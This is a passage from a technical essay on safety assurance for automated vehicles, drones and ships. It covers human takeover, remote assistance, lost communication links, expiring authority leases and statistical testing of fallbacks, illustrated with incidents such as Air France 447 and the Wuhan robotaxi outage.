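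Experiments may also make people look faster than they would be in service. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h issued a takeover request 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, before a crash scene. Each participant did nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, with a displayed countdown. Participants in such studies expect to take over soon, whereas a driver on a real motorway may not have had a request for months.

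*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 6,206 takeovers on real roads by drivers who were supposed to be supervising assistance systems. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

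These figures show that the danger can keep growing after the person has control, so the case cannot treat the transfer as the end of the hazard. They are not evidence that the drivers made things worse, since many probably took over because the gap was already closing.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. When such a car signals the driver to take over, it must keep driving. If the driver does not respond, it starts a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. The average driver makes a first input well within 10 seconds, but the slowest drivers take longer, and so does regaining steady steering. The rule works reasonably well when the driver is asleep, because the car then stops by itself. It offers less protection when a driver responds quickly but steers badly, because the car can hand over control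 once it has confirmed that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention.

### Five claims about the person

An assurance case that relies on a handover to a person has to show that the person is available, has the right information, is competent, has kept in practice, knows who is in charge, and is allowed to decline.

A person who is present may not be available to take over. Hawkins and colleagues note that monitoring is dull, that people are generally bad at it, and that they often miss the moment to intervene, as the operator in Tempe did. Under Regulation 157, a driver counts as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have indicated availability in the last 30 seconds. These signs can show that the driver is awake, but a driver can give them without having noticed a lorry ahead.

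Fatigue also affects availability. In reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, and Tesla reported about 7.5 hours of active work per shift. Neither company presents evidence of how accuracy changes over a shift, which the assurance case would need.

The drone's pilots need information that the fault or attack has not corrupted. The screen should show the drone's calculated position, the camera picture, the position from each source and the reason for the alarm. Testers can check whether each item helps by giving pilots recorded flights with false positions and removing one item from the screen at a time.

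The competence that pilots need can be expressed as a number. The image check raises 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones per 100,000 flights. Suppose that the drone asks a pilot after each alarm, and that pilots wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct positions. If only injuries to bystanders are counted, the drone should fly on after a pilot's approval if the remaining chance of a wrong position is below 1 per cent. To meet that limit, pilots must catch at least 80 per cent of the wrong positions. If they catch fewer, the drone should go to a landing site after every alarm without asking them.

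Overall accuracy would be a misleading test of this, because a pilot who approved every position would be right 95 per cent of the time and catch no errors. The service should therefore test each pilot on wrong positions. If a pilot catches all 14 wrong positions in a test, the service can be 95 per cent confident that the pilot catches at least 80 per cent of errors like those in the test.

Pilots will not maintain that skill through their regular work. With 400 flights a day, the image check would produce about eight requests a day, nearly all of them false alarms. If six pilots (an invented number) shared the shifts, each would see a wrong position about once every two weeks and might never see an attack on the whole fleet. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people lose skills they rarely use, and that handovers tend to happen in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal. Waymo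 says in its reply to Markey that it retrains its remote staff every six months and uses recordings of real events in simulation. For the drone service, such sessions should include many more wrong positions than occur in service.

Authority can be unclear even when everyone is alert. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 per cent of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system disengaged, so both were briefly controlling the car. The drone needs an explicit rule, for example that the pilot takes control only after accepting the request and seeing the drone confirm it. Until then, the drone continues its own fallback. The same rule must apply in reverse when the pilot gives control back.

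Lastly, the person needs a way to refuse. A pilot who is busy, or who cannot tell from the picture where the drone is, should be able to answer "cannot judge" in one second instead of guessing after 60. The drone can then carry on with its fallback, and it should do the same if the pilot has not answered within a set time.

People can also intervene when they should not. Hawkins and colleagues describe an operator who does not understand the system's behavior, takes control, and leaves it less safe than before. A pilot might see the drone leave its route, order it back, and send it into a crane that the camera had detected. The assurance case therefore needs a rate of wrong interventions as well as a rate of missed ones. Showing the pilot the reason for the detour would reduce wrong interventions, as would requiring a second confirmation before a command overrides an obstacle warning, but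 the confirmation takes up some of the same 60 seconds.

### Air France flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to BEA's final report (2012). The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain had gone to rest, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, in turbulence and without a reliable airspeed reading.

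| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | One co-pilot announces that he has the controls, and begins to pull the nose up |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts, and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | The speed readings are valid again, but the aircraft has climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and is stalling |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returns to the cockpit |
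| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The automation handed control to the crew because it lacked information that the crew also lacked. The procedure for this situation was to set known values for pitch and thrust, which does not require an airspeed. The crew did not apply it, and BEA thinks they probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings. Neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand.

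The alarms became harder to interpret as the situation got worse. When the measured speed was very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to a stall. Authority was also unclear. At one point one co-pilot announced that he was taking the controls, but the other took them back almost immediately without saying so.

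The speed readings were lost for about a minute, and in that time the pilots' inputs took the aircraft out of its safe range of flight. In hindsight, a fallback that held pitch and thrust steady until the readings returned might have avoided the need for an immediate handover, though it would need its own evidence of how it performs in turbulence. An assurance case should compare such a fallback with an immediate handover, and it should include tests of the handover with crews who have just lost the same information as the automation.

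### Remote assistance and remote driving

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it sends requests for help to people elsewhere. The California DMV distinguishes remote assistants, who give the vehicle information or advice and may set it a new goal, from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
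|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The software | The person |
| Effect of a one-second delay | The car gets its advice a second later | At 10 mph, the car travels 4.5 metres before a correction takes effect |
| What the case has to show | The car stays safe if advice is late, missing or wrong | The person sees enough and reacts in time, and the car can stop by itself |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the company in the first column. Its remote staff answer requests from the software, which can reject their advice. They do not watch particular cars. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that a response takes seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast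 majority of its requests before an agent answers.

The two roles are harder to tell apart when a car gets stuck. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. The company had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey. Tesla allows its staff to control a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. An assurance case for either company should argue separately for these functions, because the claim that the software can reject bad advice does not cover a person steering the car.

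The staff can also matter after a collision. The NTSB describes a collision in which a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. As in the Cruise accident, moving the car is safe only if nobody is under it.

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies treat the figure as commercially sensitive, but without it outsiders cannot work out how close the staff are to their limit on a normal day. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. An assurance case should also make its claim about the two together, since errors can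 arise between them.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such error, which happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

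The car was behaving correctly until it received the answer. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says this incident casts doubt on that. The assurance is plausible when the software can check the advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. But at the school bus, the car asked about exactly what it was uncertain about, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

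A few design changes could make such an answer less dangerous. The software could give the agent a "cannot tell" option that keeps the car where it is, and could require a second agent to confirm any answer that allows the car to move past a possible school bus. Staying put does less harm at a bus stop, where the wait is usually short, than in front of a fire engine, so the evidence needed before moving should depend on the question. For the assurance case, developers would have to measure how often agents answer each type of question wrongly, using recordings in which the right answer is known.

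Markey's office also raises the possibility that the connection was slow or that the agent had no US driving licence. Neither has been established, and the second is unlikely because the agent was in Michigan. Six drivers or vehicles made the same illegal manoeuvre that morning, so the scene may have been easy to misread, or the agent may have been influenced by the other cars, and a faster connection would fix neither problem.

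### Forty requests and two pilots

The example so far has assumed one pilot for one drone. If one transmitter spoofs all 40 drones, they all request help at once. Two pilots who each need 60 seconds per request can answer 16 drones in the 8 minutes of battery reserve, leaving 24 unanswered.

Even that is optimistic, because the last two drones get their answers when their batteries are empty, and a drone has to leave in time to reach a landing site and descend. The table uses the earlier allowance of 45.5 seconds for detection, switching and descent, and assumes that all 40 drones are in the same position.

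| Distance to the site | Headwind | Time left to wait for a pilot | Answered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km | None | 309 s | 10 | 30 |
| 5 km | None | 184 s | 6 | 34 |
| 5 km | 5 metres per second | 101 s | 2 | 38 |
| 5 km | 8 metres per second | 18 s | 0 | 40 |

On an ordinary day, a request would rarely have to wait. If about eight requests arrive at random over 12 hours, each has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of arriving while both pilots are busy, so this would happen roughly once in five years. Even with ten times as many requests, only about 1 in 160 would have to wait. The service could therefore have years of records in which a pilot answered every request immediately, and those records would be no evidence about the day of the attack. Waymo was in a similar position before the San Francisco blackout.

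Hiring more pilots is expensive. To answer all 40 drones within 184 seconds, the service would need 14 pilots on duty, who would share about eight requests a day. It can make better use of two pilots by changing how it handles requests. Drones that cannot reach a site should go to the front of the queue, ahead of those with a good fallback. The software can also combine requests that have the same cause. For example, one pilot can decide for the whole fleet whether to stop using satellite navigation. This takes one minute instead of 20, but a wrong decision affects all 40 drones.

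The case must show that the outcome is safe when a request goes unanswered, whatever the staffing. For the drone, the claim might be that it leaves for a landing site at its latest departure time, whether or not a pilot has replied. If the sites have room, this carries at most a tenth of the risk of waiting until the drone has to come down wherever it is.

Some companies already state a requirement of this kind. Aurora says that the safety of its trucks should not be affected if a remote specialist fails to respond, and that the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox replied that it monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Reducing the fleet helps when demand for assistance builds up slowly, but does little when cars already on the road all request help within the same minute. An assurance case would need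 a test in which every vehicle requests help and nobody answers.

### California's 30-second rules

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. For robotaxis and other light vehicles, the text of the rules sets these requirements from 1 July 2026 for companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit:

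- Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation must pick up calls to a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds.
- An emergency official beside the vehicle must be able to reach such staff through its voice link within 30 seconds.
- Staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or have it move as the official directs.
- The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.

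A dispatcher left on hold, as in the blackout, would now have a clear breach to report. The rules also make it harder for a company to have the call answered by somebody who knows nothing about the car. But they do not limit how long the car can take to move. The 30-second limit covers answering the call and the two-minute limit covers sending the instruction, so a car stuck behind other traffic may take much longer to leave.

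Staffing is largely the company's decision. It must describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many remote assistants it needs, but the rules set no ratio of staff to vehicles. Assistants need training and certification for each type of request. They also need a valid driving licence, but the rules don't specify a country, and about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences. Remote drivers also need a state permit, and the company must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue. The section on remote assistants has no such fatigue requirement, although a tired assistant's mistaken "No" can also send a car past a school bus.

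The 30-second limits cover calls from emergency officials, not the vehicles' own requests. A company could answer every official's call on time while hundreds of its cars waited in the road for advice. The rules require the safety case to describe response times for remote assistance and the average and maximum delay on the communication link, but they set no limit for either. A reviewer should ask how long responses take when the whole fleet calls at once, and what the cars do while they wait.

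## Losing communication

A robotaxi waiting for advice is still in contact with its company, so staff can see where it is and tell it to park. If its radio link has failed, they can do neither. Engineers use the term "lost link" for the loss of the channel between a system and the people or services that supervise it. The link carries several things, and the delivery drone needs a different substitute for each.

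| What the link carries | What stops when it fails | What has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The pilots no longer see the drone's position, camera picture or alarms | Checks on board that start a fallback without a pilot |
| Commands | The pilots cannot order a landing or a detour | Instructions stored before take-off |
| Shared data | The drone gets no new wind reports, map changes or positions of other aircraft | An age limit for each kind of data |
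| Announcements | The hospital and air traffic controllers do not learn what the drone is doing | A plan they already know, or a separate transmitter |

A drone that loses communication needs a different age limit for each kind of data it holds. A rescue helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in a minute, so its last reported position is useless within seconds, while a map of landing sites may stay usable for a day. The assurance case should state each limit and describe what the drone does when data exceeds it.

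The effect of losing communication also depends on what the people at the other end were doing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, does not let a remote operator drive, so the software keeps driving if the link is lost. But after a fallback stop, the operator may request that the vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. A vehicle that stops while its link is down cannot get that help, so its stopping place has to be acceptable for as long as the outage lasts.

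### Links that partly work

A link that fails completely is easier to detect than one that still partly works. For example, a drone may be flying at 20 metres per second while its camera picture reaches the pilot 2 seconds late and the pilot's command takes another 2 seconds to reach the drone. Even if the pilot reacts instantly, the drone will be 80 metres past the place shown in the picture when the command arrives.

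A link can also fail in one direction. If the drone still receives the pilots' messages but the pilots don't receive the drone's, the pilots' display stops updating while the drone's software registers a working link. If each side includes in every message the number of the latest message it has received from the other, both can check that the link works in both directions.

Commands that arrive late are the most dangerous partial failure. Suppose a pilot tells a drone to land while it is over an empty field, and the network holds the message for 45 seconds. By then the drone is 900 metres further on, perhaps over a school. Checking the command's signature does not help, because the command is genuine. Each command therefore needs an expiry time, after which the drone ignores it. With a limit of 2 seconds, the drone would be at most 40 metres past the place the pilot meant.

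### The two generals problem

While a link is failing, the pilot and the drone can have conflicting information about who is in control. Under the handover rule suggested earlier, the pilot takes control only after receiving the drone's confirmation. If that confirmation is lost, the drone has handed over and is waiting for orders, while the pilot thinks the drone is still flying itself. The drone could require the pilot to acknowledge the confirmation, but the acknowledgement can be lost too.

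Two generals on opposite sides of an enemy win only if both attack, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Unlike the Byzantine generals, both are honest, and the only trouble is that messages go missing. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no number of extra messages can guarantee that the two attack together.

Suppose some procedure guaranteed that the generals always make the same choice, and that they attack in at least some cases. The proof that it cannot exist runs as follows:

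1. Of all the exchanges that end in an attack, take the one in which the fewest messages arrive.
2. Look at the last message that arrives. Its sender hears nothing afterwards, so the sender cannot tell whether it arrived and attacks either way.
3. The generals always make the same choice, so the receiver must also attack if that message goes missing.
4. The exchange without that message therefore also ends in an attack, with one message fewer. This contradicts the first step.

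The only exception is an exchange in which no message arrives. The generals would then attack without having heard from each other, which doesn't help if they needed the messages to decide whether to attack.

The result rules out certainty, but a pilot might accept a very high probability. If each message has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being lost, sending it ten times leaves a 1 in 10 billion chance that none arrives. Repetition works well against random interference, but it doesn't help when a mast has lost power, because all ten copies are lost.

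### Authority that expires

The practical answer is to agree before the flight what silence will mean. The pilots' authority over the drone lasts for a fixed time, and each successful exchange of messages renews it. Computer scientists call this a lease. With a 60-second lease, it works like this:

1. The pilots' station sends a renewal and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The drone receives the renewal, starts a 60-second countdown and replies.
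3. When the reply arrives, the station counts 60 seconds from the moment it sent the renewal.
4. If no further renewal gets through, both countdowns run out, and the drone starts its fallback.

The station's countdown ends first because it starts when the station sends a renewal, while the drone's starts when the renewal arrives. If the last renewal leaves at 12:00:00 and arrives half a second later, the pilots' authority ends at 12:01:00 and the drone starts acting on its own at 12:01:00.5. The pilots therefore never think they command a drone that has stopped following their commands. If the drone's reply is lost, the station is still counting from an earlier renewal, so the pilots' authority ends sooner, which errs on the safe side.

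The lease does not contradict the proof, because neither side is ever certain that the last message arrived. The lease works because each side can measure silence without the link. The two clocks have to run at nearly the same speed, but they do not have to show the same time. A cheap clock that gains 5 seconds a day is off by about 3 thousandths of a second after a minute, and the station can allow for that by stopping a tenth of a second early.

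The lease should last about a second if the pilot steers the drone directly, because the drone would otherwise follow its last steering command for up to 1,200 metres. It can last a minute if the pilot only approves routes.

A link that works for one second in every 50 would renew a 60-second lease indefinitely, so the drone also needs a limit on total silence per flight, like its limit on time in conflict. When the link comes back after a lease has run out, the drone should continue its fallback until a pilot has seen its current position and taken a new lease. If each lease has a number, the drone can reject commands left over from an old lease.

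### How long the timer should run

Suppose 1 flight in 10 loses the link for more than 10 seconds, and 1 in 200 for more than 60 seconds (invented figures). The table compares 10-second and 60-second timers, assuming the drone flies to a surveyed site when the timer runs out. All numbers except the daily figures are per 100,000 flights.

| | 10-second timer | 60-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance flown before the fallback starts | 200 m | 1,200 m |
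| Diversions | 10,000 | 500 |
| Diversions per day, at 400 flights a day | 40 | 2 |
| Expected injuries to bystanders from diversions | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Patients seriously harmed, if nobody completes the delivery | 20 | 1 |

The 10-second timer would injure as many bystanders as ignoring every wrong position would. It shortens unsupervised flight by 50 seconds, which has little benefit. The image check raises an alarm on about 2 per cent of flights. If the alarms are spread evenly over a 10-minute flight, about 17 of the 10,000 affected drones would have one in those 50 seconds, and they can leave for a landing site without anyone's approval. Even when communication works, two pilots with 40 drones are not watching most of them.

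A lost link might still be a sign of something worse, such as a jammer that also disturbs the satellite receiver. Diverting to a surveyed site becomes the safer choice when the chance of a wrong position exceeds 1 per cent. If 100 in every 100,000 flights have a wrong position, all 100 would have to be among the 10,000 flights with a 10-second loss for the chance to reach 1 per cent. Among the 500 flights with a 60-second loss, five would be enough. A long loss can therefore justify diverting when a short one cannot. If the satellite signal disappears at the same moment as the link, the evidence is stronger and the drone should not wait for the timer.

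The drone could respond to a short silence more mildly, by slowing to 5 metres per second after 10 seconds. It would then fly 450 metres before the 60-second timer ran out instead of 1,200, putting it about 38 seconds behind. In a strong headwind, it doesn't have enough battery for this delay. A drone 5 kilometres from its site in a headwind of 8 metres per second has only 18 seconds to spare, so the timer has to be 60 seconds or the spare time on the battery, whichever is shorter.

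The service can use its own records of how long losses last to choose how long to wait before diverting. Increasing the wait from 10 seconds to 60 avoids 95 per cent of diversions here, because most losses are short. If most of the remaining losses last an hour, waiting two minutes would avoid very few more.

### Lost-link procedures for aircraft

Operators of uncrewed aircraft choose from a small set of responses to lost communication, often using several in sequence. A drone might hold its position for a minute, climb, and then return.

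| Procedure | When it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: hover or circle | The loss is short | The battery runs down |
| Climb | A building or hill blocks the signal | The drone enters heights that crewed aircraft use |
| Return | The drone has just flown the route and found it clear | The wind is against it, or a jammer lies on the way back |
| Land | A suitable place is close | Somebody is standing there |
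| Terminate: cut the power or open a parachute | The drone is about to leave its permitted area | It comes down on whatever is below |

Part 107, the US rule for small drones, lets the operator choose how a drone responds to losing communication. The pilot must ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property if they lose control of it for any reason. Part 108, a separate rule for drones flying beyond the pilot's sight, would matter more to a delivery service. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

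When an uncrewed aircraft loses its communication link, other people need to know what it will do. In US airspace, uncrewed aircraft with a transponder can transmit the code 7400 to alert controllers that the link is lost. Controllers can then keep other traffic away from the aircraft's planned route, but this only helps if the aircraft follows that route. An AI component that recalculated the best route every few seconds might find a slightly safer one each time, but other people could not predict the aircraft's path well enough to keep clear of it.

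This conflicts with the earlier advice to choose the fallback according to the place and the moment. The service can mostly satisfy both by setting the rules for choosing the fallback before take-off. For example, each stretch of the route could have one landing site and one path to it. The fallback would then still depend on where the drone is, and the hospital and the controllers could look up where it will go.

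### The Shadow that flew to Colorado

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched a Shadow surveillance drone on a training flight, and it lost its connection with the ground crew soon after leaving the catapult. The Army searched for it and concluded that it had probably crashed and disintegrated in the area, according to the Associated Press (2017). Nine days after the launch, a hiker found the 450-pound drone, which had a 20-foot wingspan, in a tree in the mountains west of Denver.

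The drone flew about 630 miles, although its normal range was 77 (Horton, *Unanswered questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*, 2017). It must have flown above 12,000 feet to clear the mountains (Fortune, 2017). It should have returned to its base automatically but did not, and it stayed in the air for more than five hours (Flying). The Army was still investigating in April (DSIAC, *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree*, 2017), and the public accounts do not establish why the return procedure failed.

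The 77-mile range was presumably the reach of the radio link, since a Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours. The crew could not control the aircraft beyond that range, but it could keep flying without them. An assurance case that used 77 miles as the boundary of the danger area would have depended on the link working, though it was supposed to cover the link's loss.

A lost-link procedure is also software, so it needs a backup that does not share its faults. A separate unit with its own position source could cut the engine when the aircraft leaves its area. This would be a small risk over empty desert but could be a large one over a town, and a false position could trigger the cutoff. The drone service might therefore prefer a unit that only commands a landing.

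The Army's wrong guess about the crash also matters, because a crew that thinks its drone has crashed nearby has no reason to warn pilots in the next state. The Army should treat a drone it has lost contact with as still flying until its battery must be empty, and warn others accordingly.

### A code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes it as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships, in effect from 1 July. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Until then, the current code sets out what a ship "should" do.

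The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) treats the communication link as part of the ship's operating conditions. The operator should monitor the link against stated requirements, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. The link should keep its capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls for some other reason, the more important data should go first.

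A fallback state has to be testable and defined in advance, and it should not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. If the ship leaves even its fallback state, the crew or operators turn to a contingency plan. IMO does not specify what the ship should do, such as hold its position or anchor, so the ship's assurance case has to justify the choice for each part of the voyage.

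The code also requires that a ship can be controlled from only one place at a time. Suppose one control centre loses contact and a second wants to take over. By the two generals argument, the second cannot be sure that the first has given up control. If authority is a lease that expires, the second centre only has to wait until the first centre's lease must have run out. This leaves a short period in which nobody on shore commands the ship.

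Other provisions are hard to meet when a ship with nobody aboard loses its link. A human master should always have the means to intervene when necessary, but a master on shore has none without the link. The ship should also be able to notify remote operators that it is entering a fallback state, but the notice would have to travel over the failed link. A second channel, such as a satellite link kept for short messages, could meet the intention of these provisions. The assurance case should still include a statement that the master cannot intervene during a total loss of communication, and should not rely on intervention in that situation.

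Sometimes a ship's communication link should be cut on purpose. If an intruder compromises the control centre, the code calls for a separate way to shut down communication and control. The ship then enters a fallback state until a secure centre can take over. The assurance case therefore has to show that the fallback is good enough to choose deliberately, which is a stricter test than being better than no fallback.

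### When a whole fleet loses contact

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis belonging to Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said the outage affected at least 100 of them, and police blamed a "system failure". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for hours. A message in one car gave a network issue as the cause, and its passenger, on an elevated ring road, could not reach customer service. Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the back of stopped cars.

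The cause was still under investigation in the days after the outage. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) quotes industry analysts who suggest that a cloud communication problem or a software weakness triggered a "safe stop" in the cars. China later suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles (S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*).

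If the analysts are right about the communication fault, the Wuhan incident shows a weakness of expiring authority. When one server renews every vehicle's lease, a fault in that server ends all the leases at about the same time, even if every vehicle's radio works. Each car then stops as designed, and together they block the city. A longer timer would only delay this, so each car needs a fallback that gets it off the road without help from the server.

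The drone service could miss the same problem in its own figures. With the 60-second timer, it averages two diversions a day, which could mean two drones every day or all 40 drones once every 20 days. The expected number of injuries is the same in both cases only if the landing sites can take 40 drones at once. If every drone chose the nearest site, one site might get a dozen, and without a link the drones could not coordinate to spread out. The service can instead assign sites before take-off, so each drone has a reserved place for every stretch of its route.

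The link may also fail for the same reason that the vehicles need help. The cellular network was down while Waymo's cars were waiting for remote staff during the San Francisco blackout, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). If so, more staff would have cleared only part of the backlog. A jammer that blocked both the satellite signal and the radio link would leave the two pilots unable to answer any of the 40 drones.

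Even a working network may not be able to carry enough data to control a whole fleet. In US Navy tests in April 2025, the Starlink satellite network struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several uncrewed boats and flying drones used so much data. Reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to a Navy safety report quoted by Reuters. That August, a global Starlink outage left two dozen of the Navy's uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*.

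The delivery service could overload its network in an emergency if its drones sent video only when they asked for help, because many might ask at once. If each video feed took 2 megabits per second, a figure invented for illustration, 40 drones would need 80 megabits per second, while ordinary operation would need almost nothing. A test with one drone would not reveal this problem. Following the IMO code's rule on priorities, each drone should first send its position and the reason for its request, which fit in a few hundred bytes, and send video only when a pilot opens the request.

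### California's rule on the link

To test without a driver in California, a manufacturer must certify that each vehicle has a communication link for remote support. The California DMV also requires a redundant communications network so that the company can continuously monitor the vehicle and the link. The application must describe what the vehicle can do if the link fails or degrades, and who does what when the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition for that reason. A reviewer can test these descriptions, but the rule sets no time limit for responding to a lost link and prescribes no particular behaviour.

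A second network may not fail independently of the first. Suppose the drone service uses two mobile networks, and each fails for more than a minute on 1 flight in 200. If the failures are independent, both networks fail on at most 1 flight in 40,000, or about once in 100 days. If a tenth of each network's failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut that hits both companies' masts, both fail on about 1 flight in 1,900, or once every five days. The description of the second network should therefore include where its masts are, how long their batteries last and whether the two companies share cables.

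Manufacturers must also report immobilised vehicles every month. The report covers how long each vehicle was stopped, how it was moved and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but the cause is not a required item, so a regulator could not tell from the required items alone whether a lost connection had stopped the car. The form also records whether several of a company's cars were stuck at the same time, but only if they were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. A server fault that stopped 100 cars in 100 different streets would appear as 100 separate entries, and somebody would have to notice that the times matched to connect them.

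## Testing the fallbacks and checking them in service

A regulator who reads monthly reports of stopped vehicles learns of a fallback failure only after it happens. Before the drones enter service, the operator has to show that their fallbacks will work, but ordinary flying gives little evidence of this. At 400 flights a day, the fleet makes 146,000 a year, and the position is wrong on only about 146 of them.

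If the drones had no monitor or fallback and always flew on, each flight with a wrong position would injure someone with probability 0.01. The chance of a whole year without such an injury would be 0.99¹⁴⁶, or 23 per cent.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p each time the drone needs it. If the trials are independent, n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

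(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To show that a fallback fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the service therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A year of flights provides 146, which is only enough to show that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent. Collecting 3,000 trials from flights alone would take about 20 years.

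A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. One failure in 3,000 trials would support a claim of only 1 in 630, and a claim of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,700 trials in total. Testers should set the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the figure looks good will sometimes succeed by luck. If the developers repair the fault, the earlier trials were run on different software, and they still count only if the case includes an argument that the repair could not have made anything else worse.

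### Forty drones in one event

The rule requires independent trials. Suppose a transmitter disturbs all 40 drones on 75 separate occasions and every drone lands safely. Those 3,000 landings are not independent, because on each occasion the drones share the same false signal, weather, map and software. If the map had shown a playground as a landing site, several drones could have failed together.

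Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation ρ between outcomes in the same event. An event with 40 drones is worth about

40 / (1 + 39ρ)

independent trials.

| Correlation within an event | Trials per event | Trials in 75 events | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 612 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 146 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 75 | 4% |

A record without failures contains no information about ρ, so a cautious assurance case counts events instead of drones. Similarly, the 1,593 stoppages in the San Francisco blackout amount to roughly one test of how Waymo's fleet handles a citywide power cut.

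### Creating the conditions

Since no-answer states are rare, the service has to cause most of them itself.

| Method | What testers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Freeze a sensor, shift the satellite position or crash the navigation software in flight | Whether the monitor, switch and fallback work together, and how fast | Faults that nobody thought of |
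| Replay | Run recorded conflicts through new software | Whether the software detects each conflict, and when | What happens next, because the recorded pictures stay the same when the software steers differently |
| Cutting links | Switch off the radio, delay messages, block one direction or stop the server | Whether timers, leases and stored plans work | Interference that disturbs other equipment too |
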